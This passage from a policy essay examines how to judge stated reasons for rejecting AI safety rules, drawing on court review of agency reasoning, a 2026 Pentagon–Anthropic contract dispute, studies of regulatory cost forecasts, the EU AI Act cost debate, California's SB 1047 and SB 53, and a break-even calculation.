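| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels experts thought of, not how often companies use each one or how well it works. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and experts who worry about capture may be more willing to discuss it. The study can't establish why any particular official rejected a measure, but it is a useful warning about the limits of private letters as evidence. If companies exert most of their influence by shaping which ideas seem realistic, an official may sincerely repeat an industry argument without ever having received a letter or a donation.

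### How courts test official reasons

Courts can demand documents that outsiders never see, and American judges apply two tests to the reasons agencies give. One test, used in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerns the quality of the reasoning. In 1981 the federal road safety agency had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, arguing that carmakers would mostly install detachable automatic belts, so the rule might save few lives for its cost.

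The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead. A majority also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since drivers who made no effort would stay belted with an automatic belt but not with an ordinary one. The justices considered only the reasons the agency had given at the time, not better ones its lawyers thought of later.

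The other test is whether the stated reason is sincere. The government failed it in the 2019 census case, when the Court found its explanation contrived. Judges don't apply either test to a governor's veto or a company's changelog, but readers can apply the first by asking whether the author considered the obvious narrower remedy, which the road safety agency had failed to do with airbags.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

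Both tests help in understanding a dispute that began when the Pentagon rejected a safety measure in a contract. Anthropic did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

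The government argued that elected leaders and commanders should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and that a supplier that objects to some missions might disable or alter its model during one of them. The first argument is a serious reason to reject Anthropic's limits, because a military that depends on a supplier's permission could lack a tool in an emergency, and voters can't remove a company's executives. But it assumes that existing law already rules out the dangerous uses, which Anthropic doubted.

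Blacklisting the company needed a further justification. In March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position, and that the designation was probably arbitrary. She reasoned that officials worried about relying on Claude could simply have stopped using it. Like the justices in the road safety case, she compared the measure with a narrower one that would have met the stated concern.

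The government's statements are also difficult to reconcile. Before the deadline, officials had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply its model on their terms. It is hard to see why they would force the company to provide a model they considered a threat to military systems.

In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. It gave great weight to the harm that judges might do by managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a conflict. Both this decision and Lin's were early rulings, which depend partly on who would suffer more while a case continues, so neither settles whether the stated reason was genuine or a pretext.

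### What the FTC's demands could add

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, may obtain better evidence about AI companies than any of these letters provides. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

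Internal documents could show when executives first discussed dropping a safety commitment and which reasons they gave each other. The explanation in Anthropic's policy would be more credible if staff had spent months discussing competitors before the company withdrew its promise to pause, and much less credible if they had mostly discussed a product launch. Executives also risk far more by lying under oath than by lying in a blog post.

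The public may see little of this material, because the FTC normally keeps it confidential unless it brings a case. If it did, it would choose which documents to quote in its complaint, and it is part of an administration that had already blacklisted one of the companies. Readers would need the companies' replies, and preferably the full documents, before drawing conclusions from a few damaging emails.

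## Predicted costs compared with later costs

Internal emails may show whether executives believed their own warnings about the cost of a safety rule. Testing whether those warnings were accurate requires adopting the rule and measuring the results, which a refusal usually prevents. Outsiders can still check how accurate cost forecasts were for other kinds of regulation, and what happened when legislators passed a weaker version of the rejected measure.

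### Forecasts for pollution and workplace rules

Most of the evidence comes from rules on pollution and workplace safety. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared government agencies' cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of what companies had spent. The paper counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's margin of error or within 25% of its estimate. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

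Forecasts of unit cost, such as the cost per plant or per ton of pollution removed, were more accurate. For rules from the two main American agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, these forecasts were often accurate, and those that were wrong were about as likely to be too low as too high.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), the working paper behind the article, gives the example of a rule that makes 100 plants cut their emissions at a forecast cost of $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If a new technology halves the cost per plant, the total falls to $10 million and the public still gets the full benefit. The total also falls to $10 million if half of the plants ignore the rule, but then the forecast cost per plant was correct and the public gets only half of the benefit.

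A 1976 rule regulated coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel. In a 1997 article for The American Prospect, Goodstein and Hodges listed the rule's predicted cost among a dozen overestimates because it was more than five times the later figure. But Harrington and colleagues report that spending was low mainly because companies had not fully complied.

Cheaper methods explain many of the other overestimates. Before American power companies had to hold tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, industry predicted a price of $1,500 a ton and the EPA predicted $750. In 1997 permits sold for around $100, partly because the initial supply was larger than expected. In another case, officials set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle after estimating that a stricter one would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. When the stricter limit took effect, farmers adapted and had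 to destroy three animals.

Some high cost forecasts look wrong later because people acted on them. If an industry's warnings delay a rule by several years, engineers have time to find a cheaper method, and the rule may cost much less than it would have on the original date. Harrington and colleagues think this happened to some extent with rules on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### Reasons not to discount every forecast

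Other reviews give less support for assuming that officials can safely reduce any cost estimate they receive. The Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) compared forecasts and outcomes for 47 American rules. Agencies had overestimated costs for 16 rules, underestimated them for 12 and been accurate for 12. They had overestimated benefits for 19 and underestimated them for two. The forecast ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 rules and too low for 14, so rules fell short of the forecast ratio more often than they exceeded it.

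Simpson (2011) explains in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* that frequent overestimates don't prove bias either. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules. Nine end up costing $80 million each and one costs $280 million. The agency overestimated nine of the ten costs, yet the total was exactly the $1 billion it predicted. Simpson found only 18 rules with usable figures for both forecast and actual total cost. He could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were right on average, but individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times that figure.

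*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers studies of 13 major EPA rules and reaches no general conclusion about whether the cost forecasts were too high or too low. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency expected. This sometimes made a rule cheaper, as when carmakers reformulated their paint instead of installing expensive equipment. It made a renewable fuel rule more expensive, because the agency had counted on cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste that never became available in large quantities. An AI law that relied on a safety test nobody had yet perfected could also cost more than predicted.

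Goodstein and Hodges also found large underestimates in programmes to clean up existing pollution. In 1972 the EPA estimated that the country needed $12.6 billion for sewage treatment, and by 1981 it had spent more than $160 billion.

All of these studies cover rules that governments adopted. If officials tend to reject the rules with the highest predicted costs, the rejected group will contain more than its share of overestimates, because an inflated forecast makes rejection more likely. It will also contain more of the rules that really would have been expensive, and nobody can tell the two apart afterwards.

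The studies also leave out slower innovation, the cost that opponents of AI rules mention most. According to the 1999 working paper, American agencies routinely counted spending on equipment and operations, but not discouraged investment or slower innovation. The record therefore gives some reason to doubt high estimates of compliance spending, especially those from industry, but very little evidence about whether warnings of stifled innovation tend to be exaggerated.

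### The price of the EU's AI Act

Two groups in the debate over the EU's AI Act started from the same percentage but produced total cost estimates that differed by a factor of about ten. The research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, had estimated for the European Commission that complying would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements.

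*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* then gave a much more alarming estimate. Mueller announced it on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. He predicted that the act would cost €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) replied that the Center had probably multiplied the 17% by all AI investment, although the Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. The original study had assumed that these make up 10% of the total, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%. If CEPS is right about the method, total investment over the five years must have been about €182 billion, since 17% of that is €31 billion. The two calculations are then:

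- All AI systems: €182 billion × 17% = €31 billion
- High-risk systems only: €182 billion × 10% × 17% = €3.1 billion

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the European economy were exposed. But the Act does not treat whole sectors as high-risk. In education, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a program that draws up the timetable. Even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, and the sectors received 35% of AI investment, the total would be about €11 billion.

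| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Cost over five years at 17% |
|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | €10.9 billion |
| 100% | €31 billion |

The predicted fall in investment has a similar problem. If high-risk systems account for 10% of investment and companies abandoned them all, investment would fall by 10%. Investment would fall further only if the Act also discouraged companies from building systems it barely regulates.

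CEPS also objected that many companies already do some of what the Act requires, such as making sure their systems are accurate, so they would not pay the full 17%. Mueller replied that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. His reply was reasonable, because a requirement that companies already meet adds neither cost nor benefit, and the Commission can't fairly discount the costs without also discounting the benefits. But a law can still be worthwhile because of its effect on companies that don't take precautions, and the Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will.

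The Center's figure for small businesses was closer to the source. The Center claimed that one high-risk product could cost a small company up to €400,000, or 40% of its profits. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center seems to have added the highest set-up cost to one year's maintenance. For a company with €1 million in profits and no such system, 40% is a fair upper estimate for the first year, but it would fall to about 7% in later years. A Commission official said the CEPS estimate came from an expert on medical devices and was for companies with 100 employees. CEPS accepted that the costs were significant for small firms.

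*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) called for a delay to the Act on behalf of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. The article was published after the correction but still repeats the 20% and 40% figures, and it does not explain the €31 billion in its headline. It also gives the association's own estimate of the cost of complying, €3.3 billion a year, which is less than a third of what the Center had predicted for 2025.

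Nobody can yet say which forecast was closest, because the Center's total was for the five years to 2025 and most of the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Compliance spending will also not include the cost of projects that companies abandon. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that developed a camera to stop animals from triggering its safety barriers at night, and gave up the project after assessing the Act's requirements. One unnamed company is weak evidence, but if there are many like it, abandoned projects will be the Act's largest cost.

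### The forecasts against SB 1047

Opponents of California's SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that companies and engineers would leave the state, that start-ups would struggle with the burden, and that developers would stop publishing open models. These predictions cannot be tested directly because the bill was vetoed. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is much weaker and provides only a partial test.

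| Prediction about SB 1047 | What outsiders can see under SB 53 | How well this tests the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Companies leave California | OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco | Weakly, since SB 53 gives them much less reason to leave |
| Start-ups struggle | The main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million | Hardly at all |
| Developers stop publishing open models | Developers still publish them | Hardly at all, since SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a risky model |

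Governor Newsom put the number of leading AI companies in California at 32 in both 2024 and 2026. This is consistent with none having left, but he may have reused the earlier figure.

Even a reliable count would be weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pessimist thought SB 1047 had a 10% chance of driving out each of ten large developers, and that SB 53 is a twentieth as burdensome. If the chance of leaving is proportional to the burden, each developer has a 0.5% chance of leaving under SB 53, so the chance that all ten stay is about 95%. An optimist who expected no departures under either law would put that chance at 100%. If all ten stay, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, and a reader who began with even odds should give the optimist's view a 51% chance of being right.

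The experience of 2026 is stronger evidence against the claim that any state law on frontier models would do serious damage. OpenAI came close to claiming this when it warned about a patchwork of state laws. According to Dario Amodei, AI progress sped up in 2026, and when OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training, neither blamed SB 53.

Progress might still have been slightly faster without the law. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) describes the same difficulty with an American rule on mercury emissions from power plants. The EPA now believes it overestimated the cost by billions of dollars. But many coal plants closed after the rule took effect, and it is very hard to say how many closed because natural gas had become cheap. AI developers' costs and release dates have also changed for many reasons since January.

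The direct cost of SB 53 to the largest developers is probably small, because several of them were already publishing safety policies and Anthropic had called the cost of its much stricter ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. SB 53 may therefore also have changed these companies' behavior less than its supporters hoped.

Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan a later study when they adopt a rule, because the necessary data are often missing afterwards. If California legislators enact the shutdown and testing requirements that a state agency recommended in November, they could get better evidence by asking developers to record staff hours, outside fees and delayed releases, starting before the law takes effect. Opponents could publish their cost predictions in the same units.

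### A break-even calculation

A forecast of cost means little until someone compares it with the harm a measure could prevent. Suppose a testing law would cost $50 million a year in total, that the catastrophe it addresses would cause $100 billion of damage, and that it would remove 10% of the risk. The law then breaks even at a yearly probability of catastrophe of:

$50 million / (10% × $100 billion) = 0.5%

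If the probability without the law is higher than 0.5% a year, or one in 200, the law is worth its cost. Changing one figure at a time has these effects:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Cost is $25 million | 0.25% |
| Cost is $500 million | 5% |
| Loss is $10 billion | 5% |
| Loss is $1 trillion | 0.05% |
| Law removes 1% of the risk | 5% |
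| Law removes 50% of the risk | 0.1% |

The cost and the risk reduction can also fall together. If the law costs only $25 million because half of the developers ignore it, it may remove only 5% of the risk, which would leave the break-even probability at 0.5%. A low cost of this kind, like the one for the coke ovens, is not an argument for the law.

Forgone benefits can easily exceed compliance spending. Suppose the law also delays new products worth $10 billion a year to the public by a week each year. The delay costs about $190 million, which raises the total cost to $240 million and the break-even probability to 2.4%. Opponents who sincerely worry about innovation are probably thinking of this cost, which is harder to measure than compliance spending.

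Two honest analysts can disagree about the law even if they agree about the danger. In the next example, both give the catastrophe a 1% chance each year, and each of their other figures is half or double the one in the original example.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $25 million | $100 million |
| Share of risk removed | 20% | 5% |
| Loss | $200 billion | $50 billion |
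| Break-even probability | 0.06% | 4% |
| Expected net benefit per year | $375 million | −$75 million |

The first analyst would sign the law and the second would veto it. Errors of this size are common even for familiar kinds of regulation, so neither analyst has to be biased or careless. If the second analyst accepted any one of the first's three figures, her break-even probability would fall to 1% and she would be indifferent between signing and vetoing.

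An official who refuses a measure because of its cost would have to state only one of the three figures, the cost itself. Readers can estimate the danger and how much the measure would help themselves, but they can't know what cost the official had in mind. Judging by the dispute over the AI Act, the official would also need to say how many companies the figure covers, whether it is for one year or several, and whether it includes things the companies already do.

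If the loss and the share of the risk removed are the same as in the original example, an official who estimates the cost at $50 million a year would be justified in refusing only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 0.5%. Many people who work on AI safety would dispute that the chance is that low. If the official's estimate were $5 billion a year, the chance would only have to be below 50%, and most of those people would agree with the refusal if they believed the estimate.
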